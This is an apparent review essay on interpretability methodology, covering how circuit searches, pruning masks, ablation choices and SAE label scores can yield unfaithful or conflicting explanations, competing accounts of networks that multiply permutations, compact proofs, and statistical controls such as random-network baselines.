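The search metric has a similar influence. In the IOI circuit, some heads lower the logit of the correct name. Conmy and colleagues never found these heads when they searched for the largest logit difference, because deleting them improves the score. They did find them when they searched for the lowest KL divergence, but only at a very low threshold, which also included many heads that the manual study had not described. Some of the circuits they optimised for logit difference did the task better than the full model, reaching a difference of more than 15 compared with about 4.

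### Learning which parts to keep

A search can also adjust all the deletions together instead of trying them in order. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) did this in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, using networks they had trained to be easy to understand. They forced most weights to be zero, leaving about 1 in 1,000 nonzero in the sparsest models, so that each neuron had only a few connections. They trained these models on Python code and wrote 20 simple tasks, such as deciding whether to close a string with a single or a double quote.

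For each task, they gave every node (a neuron, or a single channel in another part of the network) an adjustable number called a mask. A node stays on if its mask is positive. Otherwise the method fixes it at its average activation over the training data. The search adjusts the masks to minimise

task loss + c · (number of nodes kept)

where c sets the price of a node. The aim is the smallest circuit with a task loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the right answer.

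In the example with x and y, the penalty is 2c for keeping both and c for keeping either one, with no task loss in any of these cases. The penalty therefore leads to one of the two being left out on every run. This selection is systematic, but the objective does not determine which one is left out, so that choice can depend on the random starting values of the masks.

Gao and colleagues found circuits about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with the same training loss. The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron detects an opening quote, another distinguishes double quotes from single ones, and an attention head copies that information to the end of the string. Deleting the circuits' nodes from the full network severely harmed its performance on the tasks.

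Their best evidence concerns a circuit that determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. The circuit averages a signal from every opening bracket in the text, so an unmatched bracket in an earlier comment should cause an error. When they added such a comment, the model closed a simple list with two brackets. They also predicted that very long lists would dilute the average, and the full, unpruned model failed on them. These results are much stronger evidence than a low task loss because the predictions came from the circuit and concerned unfamiliar inputs.

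But Gao and colleagues examined only three tasks this closely, and chose them because they looked simple. Each took about a day of work, which included removing leftover nodes by hand. In a few cases, they also merged nodes that seemed redundant. They warn that mean ablation is an imperfect test of whether a circuit is faithful.

### Circuits for things the network doesn't do

The mask search rewards correct task answers, whether or not the full network would give them. *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* (2026), a forum post from the Anthropic Fellows Program, shows that the resulting circuits can misrepresent the network. Its author trained weight-sparse models on simple stories and largely reproduced the main result, that such models tend to have smaller circuits than ordinary ones.

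One task was to choose "he" or "she" after a phrase such as "when Rita went home,". In a nonsense version of the task, the correct word was "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. The search still found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was right more than 95% of the time. The real task needed about 10 nodes for a similar loss, so circuit size gives some warning. But someone who saw only the 30-node circuit and its low loss could conclude that the model had learned the nonsense rule.

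Conmy and colleagues had used a related control, in which they scrambled a network's weights and checked whether a search could still find a circuit that imitated the original network. All their methods did much worse on the scrambled network, but two of them, including one that learns masks, still made some progress.

A commenter on the post suggests that such circuits can arise when a search chooses deletions whose side effects combine to give the desired answer. For example, after a male name, one node might add 5 to the logit for "is" while another subtracts 5, so that they cancel in the full network. If the search deletes the second node, the first makes the pruned model predict "is", which the full network never does.

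Even on the real tasks, pruned circuits worked differently from the full network. In the full model, one attention head attended to the name, which determined the pronoun. In the pruned model, the same head attended equally to all tokens, but this still produced the right answer because the head's remaining nodes responded almost only to names. One node was active on male names in the full model but on female names in the pruned one. Another seemed to detect questions in the pruned model, but in the full model its activity at the end of a sentence was unrelated to whether the sentence was a question. Someone who labelled these nodes from the pruned model would describe the full network incorrectly.

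The author also tested a simplified form of IOI, in which the model completes "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged" with "him". Pruning used only sentences with one male and one female name. Two rules give the right pronoun for all of these sentences. One matches the gender of the first name, and the other chooses the opposite of the second name's gender. For a sentence about Leo and Peter, only the first rule gives "him".

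The author ran the search 100 times with different starting masks and data orders, and 77 runs reached the target loss. In many of these, the circuit gave the right pronoun a probability near zero when both names had the same gender. The full model gave it an average probability of 0.81 on such sentences, so it can't have been relying on the second rule. Both kinds of circuit met the loss target, and the seed influenced which one appeared. All 100 runs shared one set of tuned search settings, so the share of failures might differ with other settings.

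Part of the problem may be layer normalisation, which rescales activations to a standard size. Pruning removes most of the signal, and layer normalisation amplifies what is left. A few nodes that contribute little in the full network can then determine the answer. Fixing the scaling at its values in the full network made circuits with the same loss much larger. These circuits generalised better to same-gender sentences in the larger of two models but worse in the smaller one, so this fix isn't enough.

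The type of ablation also mattered. The author began with mean ablation, as Gao and colleagues had used, but switched to zero ablation because it usually gave much smaller circuits at the same loss. The author now thinks mean ablation might have given more faithful circuits, although the pronoun task would then have needed about 100 nodes. Choosing the ablation by circuit size, which had seemed a sign of a good explanation, may have favoured unfaithful circuits. The failures also don't directly apply to the circuits that Gao and colleagues published, which came from mean ablation and different data.

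The commenter proposes deleting a random subset of the nodes outside the circuit in each test, instead of all of them at once, or letting an adversary choose the subset that harms the circuit most. In the example with "is", the node that subtracts 5 would then stay on in about half of the random tests, and the false circuit would fail in those tests. An unrestricted adversary could exploit random noise to break even a faithful circuit, so the commenter's team makes it use one choice for a whole batch of inputs. The team uses the idea in a related method that splits a network's weights into parts, so its effect on these circuits remains untested.

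This remedy would not solve the problem of redundant connections. A circuit that contains only y gives the right output whether x is on or off, so it passes every random or adversarial test. The remedy can rule out circuits that depend on particular deletions, but it gives no basis for choosing between two routes that the network really has.

*The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable* (2026) tests whether individual weights are interpretable across all the training data, rather than on one task at a time.

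### Thousands of defensible searches

Each choice described so far can change a circuit on its own. *Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) varied many of them together to find out how often two competent analysts would report different things about the same model. The study used GPT-2 small and the IOI task, and took every setting from published software. It searched for circuits with methods that use gradients to estimate the importance of all the connections at once, which is faster than testing them one by one.

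Of the 15,840 usable combinations of settings, 8,279 produced no circuit that met the required score, which left 7,561. Fixed rules then turned each circuit into a short statement like one a company might file under the EU's AI Act, which requires technical documentation for high-risk systems. The main version described the circuit's location as mostly early, middle or late layers, and its size as sparse, moderate or distributed.

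Two randomly chosen circuits led to different statements 73.2% of the time. The maximum possible with nine statements is about 89%. The most common statement was "early layers, distributed" (41% of circuits), followed by "late layers, sparse" (28%). The median pair of circuits shared only 4% of their combined connections.

Mahale then held one choice fixed at a time and compared only circuits that shared it.

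| Choice held fixed | Pairs with different statements |
| --- | --- |
| None | 73.2% |
| Evaluation metric | 59.4% |
| Type of ablation | 70.1% |
| Search objective | 70.2% |
| Score threshold | 70.7% |
| Type of corrupted prompt | 70.9% |
| Prompt variant | 72.3% |
| Seed | 73.1% |

The evaluation metric mattered most, and the seed hardly mattered. In this study the seed only determined which prompts the search used, not the starting masks, so its small effect doesn't contradict the results of the 100 pruning runs.

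Miller and colleagues had shown that changing the type of ablation can change the question being tested, so some of these disagreements may not be real conflicts. But two circuits found with the same type of ablation still led to different statements 70.1% of the time, so differences in ablation type can't account for most of the disagreement.

Circuit size explains much more of the disagreement. The circuits ranged from 10 to 10,000 connections, so a large circuit will get a different size label from a small one. Mahale removed size from the statement, leaving only the location (early, middle or late layers), and compared only circuits with the same number of connections. The statements then differed in 27.1% of pairs. This is the fairer estimate of how often analysts would disagree about where in the model the behaviour takes place, because the 73.2% figure also includes disagreement about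 how much of the model is involved.

With size held fixed, statements that still included the size label differed in 27.5% of pairs for circuits found by the searches and in 42.3% of pairs for random circuits of equal size. The searches therefore found something about the model. Without the control for size, the random circuits misleadingly appeared more stable, with statements differing in 67.7% of pairs, against 73.2% for circuits from the searches. Random circuits with 1,000 or more connections involve every component of the model, so they all produce the same statement.

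The metrics also differed in how often they yielded a circuit. Comprehensiveness, which scores a circuit by how much its removal harms the model, yielded none in 13 of 3,960 combinations, while sufficiency, which scores how well the circuit does alone, yielded none in 3,083. As a result, more than half of the circuits in the final comparison came from comprehensiveness, and a more balanced set might give a different figure.

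The study covers one model and one task, and Mahale wrote the rules that produce the statements. Halving or doubling the boundaries between size classes changed the 73.2% by only about one percentage point. Other kinds of statement could still be much more stable. For example, a statement that names the few heads that most circuits share might hold under many changes of method. Mahale planned to repeat the study on a Pythia model but had not done so.

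### Different circuits, one computation

Disagreement between circuits matters less if they all carry out the same computation, and Bayat Makou and colleagues argue that they often do. They used a copying task in which the model sees a sequence such as "A B C D", then other words, then "A B C", and has to output D. They ran ACDC on five Pythia models, separately for five groups of words ranging from common to rare. Three random samples of words per group in each model gave 75 circuits.

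Circuits for common and rare words overlapped slightly less than circuits for the same kind of word. This is weak evidence that the model has special machinery for rare words, because most connections that appeared for only one group of words disappeared when the researchers drew a new sample from that group. Adding these group-specific connections to the ones all groups shared also improved performance on every group almost equally. Bayat Makou and colleagues call this apparent difference between groups "phantom specialization".

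In the largest model, only 21–27% of connections appeared in all three circuits for the same group of words, but each circuit worked about equally well on the other samples. The paper attributes this to redundancy. When several routes are available, a small difference in the prompts can determine which one ACDC deletes first, as the order of visits did with x and y.

Equal accuracy doesn't establish a shared computation, so the researchers also swapped activations between prompts with common and rare words. The output almost always followed the swapped activations. But they report the result for the layer where swaps worked best, which was close to the end of most of the models. Activations there may already contain the answer, in which case the swap would work however the model had computed it. The connections that appeared in at least three of the five conditions are better evidence of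 a shared computation. In the four larger models, these connections alone performed almost as well as the full circuits, and they included the attention heads that earlier research had identified as the copying mechanism.

The researchers also checked that their method could detect a real difference. They trained small transformers to copy from the prompt after one cue and recall a memorised answer after another, and confirmed by ablation that the two rules used different components. Circuits for the same rule overlapped by 79% and worked on each other's data, while circuits for different rules overlapped by 21%, and the connections specific to one rule did not help on the other.

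Mahale replies that the IOI circuits can't all be versions of one computation, because they get different examples right. Their agreement was barely above chance, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.015, where 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement. This shows that the circuits aren't interchangeable, but not that the model has many mechanisms, because many of the circuits may be poor. The smallest ones, with 10 connections, make up a third of the total and were right only about half the time. Two circuits that are each right 95% of the time, with unrelated errors, would also have a kappa of zero, even though they agree on about 90% of examples.

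The two studies are compatible if their circuits differ in quality. Bayat Makou and colleagues used one search method with one threshold per model, and their circuits kept at least 80% of the model's accuracy in the four larger models. They also tried a gradient-based method, similar to those in Mahale's study, at the same circuit sizes, and its circuits were right only 2–15% of the time in those models. Circuits that do the task well may mostly share one core, while poor circuits may differ more because they can fail in many ways. Repeating Mahale's comparison using only circuits that closely match the full model on new prompts would test this directly.

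The definition of a close match would affect that test too. When Bayat Makou and colleagues kept every outgoing connection of each component in the shared core, instead of only the connections ACDC had selected, accuracy rose by 22 to 85 percentage points. For the IOI circuit, by contrast, Miller and colleagues found higher scores when they tested only the selected connections. Neither test is always more lenient, so a score means little unless the researcher says which test was used.

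Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend running at least three searches and keeping the connections that appear in most of them. This removes many chance results of a single search, but it can also remove real redundancy. If any one of three connections is enough, and each search keeps a different one, none of them appears in a majority of the circuits. The combined circuit then leaves out all three and fails. Listing the connections that replace one another across runs would preserve the redundancy, but it would make the diagram larger and less tidy.

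## Competing accounts of networks that multiply group elements

A circuit search determines which connections get reported, and people who study a network by hand also have to choose what structure to look for. In 2023, two teams analyzed small networks with the same architecture that had learned the same mathematical task, but they reported different algorithms. A third team later argued that each had described part of one mechanism. It tested this by trying to use an explanation of a network to prove that the network gives the right answers.

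### The task with three objects

A group is a set with an associative rule for combining any two elements into an element of the set. One element, the identity, changes nothing, and every element has an inverse that undoes it. The permutations of a row of objects form a group, where combining two permutations means doing one after the other. Three objects have six permutations, and five have 120.

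The network receives two permutations, x and y, and has to pick their product xy, which means applying y and then x. Suppose x swaps the objects in places 1 and 2, and y swaps those in places 2 and 3. The object in place 1 stays there under y, and x then moves it to place 2. The object in place 2 ends up in place 3, and the one in place 3 ends up in place 1.

A representation assigns each group element g a matrix ρ(g) so that ρ(x)·ρ(y) = ρ(xy). For a permutation g, this matrix can have a 1 in row j and column i if g moves the object in place i to place j, and zeros elsewhere. The trace of a matrix is the sum of its diagonal entries, which here counts the objects that stay in place. To score a candidate z for the product xy, we take the trace of ρ(xy)·ρ(z)⁻¹. This counts the objects that xy and z move to the same place, so it is largest when z = xy.

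A subgroup is a group within a group, such as the two permutations that leave place 1 alone. Combining every member of a subgroup with one fixed element gives a coset. If we follow each of those two permutations with a swap of places 1 and 2, we get the coset of permutations that send 1 to 2. There are nine cosets of this kind, one for each choice of start and destination, and every permutation belongs to three of them. We can also score z by counting how many of these cosets contain both z and xy.

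| Candidate z | 1, 2, 3 go to | Trace | Cosets shared with xy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| identity | 1, 2, 3 | 0 | 0 |
| swap 1 and 2 | 2, 1, 3 | 1 | 1 |
| swap 2 and 3 | 1, 3, 2 | 1 | 1 |
| swap 1 and 3 | 3, 2, 1 | 1 | 1 |
| xy | 2, 3, 1 | 3 | 3 |
| yx | 3, 1, 2 | 0 | 0 |

Both methods give every candidate the same score, so only the intermediate steps can show which one a network uses.

### The matrix account

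Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed that networks multiply matrices. Their main network had 128 hidden neurons and learned S5, the group of permutations of five objects, from 40% of the possible pairs. On their account, the input weights store the matrices ρ(x) and ρ(y), the hidden neurons multiply them, and the output weights compute the trace for each candidate answer.

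The matrices come from irreducible representations, which can't be split into smaller ones. The 3-by-3 matrices above can be split, because they all leave the vector (1, 1, 1) unchanged. Removing that direction leaves an irreducible representation with 2-by-2 matrices. Doing the same for five objects gives the four-dimensional "standard" representation. The main network used this one and the "sign" representation, a single number that is 1 if a permutation takes an even number of swaps and −1 if it takes an odd number.

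The traces of these two representations explained 84.8% of the variance in the network's logits, and removing the rest didn't change the loss. The evidence from the hidden layer was more mixed. In the neurons for the standard representation, ρ(x), ρ(y) and ρ(xy) together explained 88% of the variance, but the product ρ(xy) accounted for only 11.3%. Ablating the ρ(xy) part still raised the loss from about 0.000002 to 7.55, which is worse than the 4.79 of uniform guessing, while ablating the parts for ρ(x) and ρ(y) had no effect.

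The ablations are weaker evidence for matrix multiplication than they look. The output is a weighted sum of the hidden neurons, so those neurons must carry information about xy however the network obtained it. Chughtai and colleagues compared the parts they had identified with the rest of the network, but they did not test another algorithm. They worked out how the neurons multiply only for the sign representation, where each matrix is a single number. The traces also fitted some networks much less well, explaining between 39% and 85% of the logit variance in four S5 networks. Chughtai and colleagues attributed the poorer fit to ReLUs being able to multiply matrices only approximately.

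### The coset account

In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) used the same architecture but trained their own networks, 128 on S5 and 100 on permutations of six objects. They concluded that each neuron tests whether xy belongs to a particular coset.

With three objects, a neuron can test whether xy sends 1 to 2 by assigning the values −1, 0 and 1 to places 1, 2 and 3. It takes the value of the place that x moves to place 2 and subtracts the value of the place to which y moves 1. If xy sends 1 to 2, these are the same place, so the result is zero. In the example, both are place 1, so the neuron computes −1 − (−1) = 0. A positive result makes the neuron fire, which lowers the logits of all answers that send 1 to 2. The neuron stays off when the result is negative as well as when it is zero, so other neurons have to detect the negative cases.

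To look for such neurons, Stander and colleagues measured how much each neuron's input varied within the cosets of every subgroup (S5 has 156). More than 99.2% of neurons were concentrated on the cosets of some subgroup, most of them almost perfectly. Removing the remaining neurons left accuracy unchanged in 126 of the 128 S5 networks and lowered it to 99% and 98% in the other two.

They also tested the matrix account directly and found no evidence that the networks store or multiply matrices, except for the sign representation. They pointed out that logits based on shared cosets would correlate with traces anyway, as in the table. The output weights of neurons for the same coset had an average correlation of 0.81. The correlation was about zero for neurons whose subgroups differed only in how the objects are numbered, although such neurons often use the same representation.

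### A control for the interventions

Stander and colleagues then changed the networks in ways that should help or harm a coset mechanism. For example, they replaced the ReLU with an absolute value, which lets one neuron respond to both positive and negative results. The change lowered the loss, which they considered strange and not predicted by the matrix account.

In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) repeated the interventions on networks that add numbers modulo 53. Because 53 is prime, this group's only subgroups are the identity alone and the whole group, so these networks can't use the coset algorithm. The table gives average accuracy over 128 runs for each task.

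| Intervention | S5 | Addition modulo 53 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 99.99% | 99.55% |
| Swap the left and right embeddings | 1% | 3.85% |
| Flip the sign of one input | 0% | 0% |
| Flip the sign of both inputs | 100% | 99.69% |
| Absolute value instead of ReLU | 100% | 99.88% |
| Add noise with mean 1 | 88% | 49.80% |
| Add noise with mean −1 | 98% | 83.17% |

Every change had a similar effect on both tasks, and taking the absolute value lowered the loss on both. The interventions could have produced evidence against the coset account. They did not, but this supports the account only weakly.

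*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) finds that neurons in networks for modular addition respond to "approximate cosets", even where exact ones don't exist. The networks for addition modulo 53 may therefore resemble the S5 networks more than assumed, which makes them a less clear-cut control.

### How the two accounts fit together

Wu and colleagues trained another 100 networks on S5. In all of them, each neuron used a single irreducible representation and had inputs concentrated on cosets, the properties that both earlier teams had reported. Differences in the weights the teams studied therefore can't explain the disagreement.

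They proved that a neuron's input weights have both properties exactly when they come from what they call a ρ-set, a set of vectors that a representation's matrices permute. With three objects, the ρ-set can be the corners of an equilateral triangle. The numbers −1, 0 and 1 in the example are the corners' positions along one direction. The full circuit has at least one neuron for every ordered pair of corners, and all these neurons use the same direction.

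This fills a gap in the coset account, which doesn't specify the numbers. If two places had almost the same number, the neuron would barely fire on many products outside its coset, and the network would make mistakes. The coset account also leaves the output weights largely unspecified and omits the bias that the networks add to their logits.

The matrix account doesn't cover the ReLU step. In the formula from Wu and colleagues, the logit for z is a weighted sum of the entries of ρ(x⁻¹zy⁻¹), and the trace is the special case that adds up only the diagonal entries. In the three-object example, the nine neurons give the right answer a score of 0, two of the single swaps −1, and the third −2, although all three swaps have the same trace. A network that works this way would only partly match the traces, which may help explain the low figures for some of the networks in the matrix study.

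The ρ-set account also explains a result that had puzzled Chughtai and colleagues, whose networks learned the standard representation much more often than another four-dimensional one. The smallest ρ-set has five vectors for the standard representation and ten for the other, so a complete circuit needs 25 neurons for the first and 100 for the second.

### What led each team to its account

Chughtai and colleagues credit a conversation at a party with the link between S5 and representation theory. They took most of their methods from earlier work on modular addition, which had found that networks use waves of particular frequencies. Those waves are irreducible representations of the group for modular addition, so the new account included the earlier result as a special case. They mainly measured how much of the weights and activations lay in the space of each representation. They also saw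 clusters corresponding to cosets in a plot of the embeddings, but the subgroup changed between runs and the plotting method was random, so they couldn't say whether the clusters meant anything.

Stander and colleagues began with the same mathematics and also saw that the activations concentrated on particular representations. They changed direction when they plotted the inputs to individual neurons and noticed that one neuron's input was nearly constant on the cosets of a subgroup with 20 elements. They then measured every neuron against every subgroup. They couldn't explain why each neuron used only one representation when the cosets of most subgroups involve several.

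Each team chose measurements that suited the structure it had in mind, and each found something real. But neither team's measurements could show whether that structure was enough to determine the network's answers.

### Proving a lower bound on accuracy

*Compact proofs* address this by turning an explanation into a guarantee about the network. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) introduced the method on small transformers that find the largest of several numbers. For group multiplication, it works as follows:

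1. Use the explanation to build an idealised network that follows it exactly.
2. For each pair of inputs, calculate the margin by which the idealised network prefers the right answer to the best wrong one.
3. Calculate how much the differences between the real and idealised weights could reduce that margin at worst.
4. Count the pairs for which some margin must remain. The real network is certain to answer these correctly.

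If the margin for a pair is 10 and the differences can reduce it by at most 6, the real network must be right on that pair. If they can reduce it by 12, the proof fails, even if the network is right. A wrong explanation can therefore weaken the guarantee but can't make it false.

Testing all 14,400 pairs would give the exact accuracy without any explanation, so the proof also has to be quicker than testing every pair. The ρ-set account allows this because its idealised network has the same margin for every pair, so the second step needs only a single run. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) points out that compact proofs reward both accuracy and simplicity, whereas a measure of fit rewards only accuracy.

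All 100 networks answered essentially every pair correctly. Wu and colleagues used the ρ-set account to prove a lower bound on accuracy that averaged 50.4% across the networks, in about a third of the time that direct testing took. The bound was close to 100% for about half the networks and 0% for the rest. The coset account gave a bound of 0% for every network, and they couldn't get a useful bound from the matrix account either.

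This case therefore differs from the XOR network, where many complete explanations passed every test. Here the matrix and coset accounts were both incomplete, and stricter evidence favoured an account that combined them. But a bound of 0% doesn't refute the coset account, whose observations held in all the networks. Wu and colleagues wrote the proof procedure for the coset account as well as their own, and acknowledge that some of its worst-case assumptions may have been too strong.

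Wu and colleagues' own account covers fewer networks than the two older observations do. Inspection showed that 45 of the 100 networks departed from it, either because neurons used different directions or because some pairs of vectors had no neuron. On A5, a group of 60 permutations, 78% of networks departed from it. They discovered from the failed proofs that their understanding of some networks was incomplete, which a high score on a measure of fit might not have revealed.

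For the proofs, Wu and colleagues ran the procedure that finds the ρ-sets several times on each network, because it is fragile, and kept the version with the highest bound. Choosing the best of several fits can exaggerate an ordinary score, but it doesn't exaggerate these bounds because each one is valid.

The method may be hard to use on large networks. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* identifies small errors with no pattern as a major obstacle, because a worst-case proof has to allow for all of them adding up. Even in the small S5 networks, Wu and colleagues couldn't prove a meaningful bound on the loss, which depends on the network's confidence as well as its answers.

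### Later results on how these networks learn

Recent theoretical work supports part of the ρ-set account. In *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied networks that square their hidden values instead of applying a ReLU and that train on every pair. They proved that each neuron almost surely settles on one irreducible representation (and its complex conjugate, if different). They also derived the relation between a neuron's input and output weights that Wu and colleagues had measured. *Sequential Group Composition* (2026) reaches an essentially equivalent result for products of longer sequences.

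The theorem from He and colleagues describes individual neurons, so it doesn't establish that neurons in an S5 network share a direction or cover every pair of vectors. He and colleagues do describe how neurons work together for groups where the order of multiplication doesn't matter, such as modular addition. In that case, the representation that starts out strongest in a neuron comes to dominate it, so the random starting weights determine which representations the network uses.

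*Math for AI safety* (2026) notes that, for groups in general, researchers still find out which representations a network has learned only after training it. Chughtai and colleagues trained 50 S5 networks with different seeds, and the networks varied in how many representations they learned and which ones. An explanation that names the representations in one network may therefore be wrong about another, even if both use the same general algorithm.

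## Why plausible explanations are accepted

The first two teams to study networks that multiply permutations each found a coherent algorithm that fit their measurements. Such explanations are easy to believe, even when they turn out to be incomplete. How convincing a surrogate is also affects which one gets reported, because an analyst who is convinced by one usually stops looking for others.

### Plausibility and faithfulness

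In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish plausibility from faithfulness, which researchers often confuse. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, while faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the model's reasoning. Faithfulness therefore includes mechanistic faithfulness when an explanation describes internal steps. A text generator trained on reasons written by people will give plausible reasons for a model's decisions, but the model may not have used them. Jacovi and Goldberg suggest that the worst case may be a judge who sees a defendant's risk score with a plausible but unfaithful explanation and mistakes that explanation for the model's reasoning.

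Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue that people can't judge whether an explanation is faithful by inspecting it, because anyone who already understood the model wouldn't need an explanation. Testing whether explanations help users doesn't establish faithfulness either. Suppose a system highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would make better decisions because they would trust the model more when it was right, but the highlights would misdescribe its reasoning every time.

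Plausibility and faithfulness can still be correlated. *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2024) compared explanations that language models wrote for their own answers, and found that models whose explanations GPT-4o judged more plausible also tended to score higher on a measure of faithfulness. The sample was small, and models tuned to follow instructions did well on both, so general ability may explain the correlation. A correlation across models is also little help in choosing between two explanations of the same model.

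### Labels for networks with random weights

An SAE can have tens of thousands of latents, too many for people to label by hand, so researchers show a language model some texts on which a latent fires and ask it to write a label. They then test whether a language model can use the label to recognise where the latent fires. A high score seems to show that the latent stands for a concept the network has learned.

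Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained TopK SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on versions of the same models with random weights, which had learned nothing. Llama 3.1 70B wrote and tested labels for 100 latents from each SAE. In the main test, called fuzzing, it judged whether the words marked in a text fit the label. The score is the probability that the model ranks a correctly marked text above an incorrectly marked one, so guessing gives 0.5.

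The versions differed partly in their embeddings, the vectors that represent each token (a word or part of a word) as it enters the network. The last column describes the results for the largest model.

| Version | Embeddings | Other weights | Label scores |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trained | trained | trained | well above chance |
| Randomised, embeddings kept | trained | random | overlap with trained |
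| Fully randomised | random, but fixed for each token | random | overlap with trained |
| Before training | random, but fixed for each token | random | overlap with trained |
| Noise control | a new random vector at each occurrence | trained | near chance |

In the smallest models, the randomised versions scored relatively low, and the gap narrowed as the models grew.

Many latents in the random networks responded to a single word. One fired on "papers", and its label was correct. Another fired on "Stark" in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark", but its label described people or entities with authority over something. Someone who read only that label could conclude that a random network had a concept of authority.

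The obvious objection is that the text itself has structure. Even with random embeddings, the network receives the same vector for "papers" each time, and random layers can preserve enough of that vector for an SAE to find it. The noise control removes these fixed vectors and the scores fall to chance, which supports this explanation. Heap and colleagues accept that an SAE may correctly describe the simple computation in a random network. A label can therefore describe a latent correctly and score well without showing that training produced anything.

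In later layers of the trained models, SAE latents responded to a wider range of tokens, and some of these broad latents also had high label scores. In the random models, latents mostly responded to one or a few tokens. The average label score didn't capture this difference, so the results don't show that SAEs find nothing more in trained networks than in random ones.

Tests with a known right answer can separate trained networks from random ones more clearly. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviews an experiment in which researchers used SAE latents from networks that read chess moves to reconstruct the positions of the pieces. The reconstruction scored 0.85 with a trained network and 0.01 with a random one. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) looked for interpretable features directly in the raw dimensions of three language models, without SAEs.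 Its unsupervised search found no features in random versions of two models, and one feature that made no sense in a random version of the third.

### What label scores reward

Later studies changed the SAE or the test instead of the network. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, fully trained SAEs had an average label score of 0.90, and SAEs whose latents had to stay close to their random starting directions scored 0.88. When the researchers froze the encoder, which determines when each latent fires, only about 30% of latents scored above 0.7. Shi and colleagues point out that the rest of each SAE was still trained, so these SAEs weren't fully random. They also cite a test of control over the IOI task, in which SAEs with frozen random directions did much worse than trained ones.

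The test texts can also reveal the answers. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, studied stored fuzzing tests for an SAE on GPT-2 small. Texts averaged 3.6 marked tokens when the latent didn't fire and 1.9 when it did. A rule given the number of marks in the non-firing texts, but not the label, scored 0.969, where guessing scores 0.5. Language models that read the labels scored 0.838. Chen found no sign that the models were counting marks, so their scores may reflect the labels, but 0.838 is poor evidence for a label when a rule that doesn't use the label scores higher.

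A researcher who publishes only the best-scoring latents adds another selection step. Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, varied the texts, the random sample of examples, the model that wrote the labels and the wording of the labels. Together these choices affected scores more than the SAE's architecture did. When they drew a new random sample from the same texts, the top ten latents overlapped with the previous top ten about as much as chance would predict on three of four measures. A list of a dictionary's "most interpretable" latents can therefore depend mainly on the sample, even if the average score hardly changes.

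### The dead salmon

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis at the time found brain regions whose activity appeared to predict the emotions in the photographs. This happened because the analysis tested many locations without correcting for the number of tests. At the usual 5% threshold, 200 tests of noise give about ten false positives.

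In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux and colleagues argue that interpretability needs similar statistical controls. They use "dead salmon" for an explanation that an analysis returns from a system known to lack the relevant mechanism. Their proposed test runs the same analysis on the real network and on B random versions of it, then calculates

p = (1 + number of random versions that score at least as high) / (B + 1)

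With 20 random versions, the smallest possible p is 1/21, or about 0.048. With 100, it is about 0.0099.

They applied the test to probes, which are simple models trained to read a property from a network's activations. Probes on every layer of BERT, a language model, told positive film reviews from negative ones better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on 100 random versions of BERT. A random network still passes on some information about which words a review contains, and words like "awful" may be enough to tell whether the review is positive. Only probes on BERT's middle layers beat those on the random versions at identifying parts of speech.

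Some results pass the test. In Pythia-160M, probes for the latitude and longitude of named places already reached an R² of about 0.45 on the embeddings. Random layers lowered this to about 0.38, while the trained layers raised it slightly, and by the final layers the trained model's R² was clearly higher. The comparison shows how much the trained layers add to what the embeddings already contain.

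Méloux and colleagues call this test a low bar because it can show that an explanation depends on training, but many incompatible explanations of a trained network may pass it. They therefore want researchers to state in advance what an explanation should predict, measure its remaining error and uncertainty, and report the whole set of explanations that fit equally well. They exempt exploratory work, which is meant to suggest hypotheses.

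### Choosing between conflicting explanations

Analysts who do see several explanations may have no good way to choose among them. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists at US technology and finance companies who used LIME and similar methods. Twenty-two of the 25 almost always used more than one method on the same prediction, and 21 often found that the methods disagreed. They mostly counted methods as disagreeing when the top features, the order of those features or the direction of their effects differed.

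One participant described a loan refusal with two alternative explanations. In one, a bankruptcy had counted towards refusal, and in the other it had counted against refusal. The participant said that the prediction could be trusted with the first explanation but not with the second. The same model made the prediction in both cases, so the difference in trust came from which explanation matched the participant's idea of how lending should work.

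In a separate online study, Krishna and colleagues showed 24 data scientists pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of responses, they used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or didn't know how to decide. Some of the paired explanations may have answered different questions, since the methods define importance differently. The sample was also small and from 2022, so the percentages are at best a rough guide to what analysts do now.

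In a user study reported in *How do I fool you?*, Lakkaraju and Bastani (2020) found that experts' trust in a model depended on which features its explanation showed.

### The appeal of short explanations

An explanation can also seem plausible because it is simple. Lombrozo (2007), in *Simplicity and Probability in Causal Explanation*, asked people to explain a patient's two symptoms with either one invented disease that caused both or two that caused one each. People preferred the single disease when all else was equal, and they needed disproportionately strong evidence to switch when the stated frequencies favoured two diseases. Those who chose an unlikely single disease also tended to overestimate how common it was.

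For example, suppose one patient in 1,000 has the disease that causes both symptoms, and each of the other two diseases independently affects one in 20. Then one patient in 400 has both of the other diseases, so the two-disease explanation is 2.5 times as likely as the one-disease explanation. Someone who prefers the explanation with fewer causes will choose the less likely one.

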